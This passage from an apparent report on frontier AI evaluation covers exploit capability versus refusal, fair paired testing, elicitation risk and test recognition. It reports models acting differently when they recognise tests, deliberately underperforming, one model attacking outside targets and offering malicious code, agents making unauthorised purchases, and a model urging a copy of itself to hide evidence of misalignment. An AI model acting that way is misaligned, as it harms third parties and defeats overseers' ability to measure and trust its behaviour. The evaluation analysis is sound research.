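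OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra cover both the model's ability to write exploits for computer attacks and its refusal to write them. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, the model scored 100% on one test of turning known flaws into working exploits and 42.4% on another. It also reports that the public version, at its release in September 2026, refused to write even proof-of-concept exploits. The company planned to loosen its safeguards within weeks to help defenders, which would make the model refuse less often but leave its ability unchanged.

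The same comparison can show how much a safeguard contributes. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of cases. With it, the rate was 8.0%. For Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. The policy therefore cut Sol's rate by more than half but barely changed Astra's, a difference that testing only with the policy would not have revealed.

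### Making the comparison fair

The tasks for a behaviour and its opposite should be about equally difficult. If a specialist would need an hour for the repair tasks and a week for the attack tasks, a higher repair score is weak evidence that the model is better at repair. Evaluators have to judge difficulty by something other than the model's performance, such as how long people take. If they chose tasks on which the model performed equally well, they would find equal skill even if the model were better at one behaviour. Using the same flaws for both kinds of task helps, although some flaws are much easier to repair than to exploit.

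An evaluator also needs to put the same effort into eliciting each behaviour. Suppose a model succeeds at 20% of attacks and 60% of repairs on a single attempt. If the evaluator allows ten independent attempts at each attack but only one at each repair, the scores will be about 89% and 60%, and the model will seem better at attacks. Giving each task the best tools available within the same budget is fairer than giving both tasks identical tools, because the paired tests on software showed that an agent's tools can suit one task much better than the other.

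Evaluators should count refusals separately from failures. If a model attempts 80 of 100 attacks, succeeds at 40 and refuses the other 20, its ability on these tasks is between 40% and 60%. It is 40% if the model would have failed every task it refused, and 60% if it would have succeeded at all of them. As a control, the evaluator can add harmless tasks that need the same skill, such as exploiting a practice program built for students. If the model does well on these but refuses a realistic target, the evaluator can conclude that it has much of the skill, even without testing a version that lacks safety training.

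Evaluators should report every "can" figure with the amount of effort put into eliciting the behaviour and the kind of access to the model it assumes. The 4% for Model B would be much more reassuring after months of fine-tuning by specialists than after an afternoon of prompting.

### The risk of eliciting harm

Measuring the harmful side properly may be dangerous. Bowen and colleagues concede that a model version that refuses nothing is a security risk, and recommend strictly controlling who can use it. They also suggest that developers publish only whether a model crossed a threshold, and share the details confidentially with government agencies.

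Secrecy can't prevent an agent from causing damage during the test. The hacking tasks with the planted answer came from a collection that was central to a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by isolating its tests more strictly. After finding that Astra might reach the Critical level, it also encrypted the model's saved versions, began monitoring every run where the model used tools, and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. In the September card for its 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

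The danger is greatest for agents that attack computers, and much smaller for a model that answers multiple-choice questions. Evaluators can reduce it by starting with small, isolated tasks and stopping once they have their answer. If a developer requires strong safeguards for any model that succeeds at 30% or more of attacks, a model that scores 40% needs them, whether or not more effort would raise its score to 70%. But a paired test of whether the model is as good at attack as at repair does require finding out how high the score can go, so it involves riskier work. A developer may reasonably stop once it knows whether the model needs safeguards.

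Skipping the tests altogether would be worse, because a thief with a copy of the model would still run them, and the developer would have no basis for deciding how well to protect the model.

### Models that recognise tests

Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown signs of recognising a test in about 13% of automated transcripts. The same month, Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and the company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

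Models' recognition of tests has become a larger problem since then. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more than its earlier models, and reports that Mythos 5 doesn't always put its awareness into words. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

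A simple formula shows how much recognition can hide:

observed rate = q × (rate when the model recognises the test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it doesn't),

where q is the share of tests that the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests, and never in those it recognises. If it recognises half of them, it misbehaves in 4% of the rest. If it recognises 95%, it misbehaves in 40% of the rest. Evaluators can't simply plug in the rates above, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

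Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked only because it believed nothing was real. However, models from other developers have attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that parts of their environment were simulated.

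This problem affects dispositions more than capabilities. If a model recognises a capability test and fails on purpose, evaluators can often recover the ability by fine-tuning. They can't measure a disposition this way, because fine-tuning may change it. For a model that often recognises tests, the "does" figures in the table of four measurements are therefore harder to trust than the "can" figures.

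More realistic tests are a partial remedy. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past conversations and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete the last step of each with simulated tools. A judge model, shown an original and a simulated version side by side, mistook the simulated version for the original 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra committed 34 serious violations and Sol 73, but Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in only 2.8%. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had done so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in this kind of work, unless Astra often recognises tests without mentioning it.

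In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) writes that it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models display far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection. Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR argues that checking whether a model has learned to evade detection requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in a traditional pre-release test.
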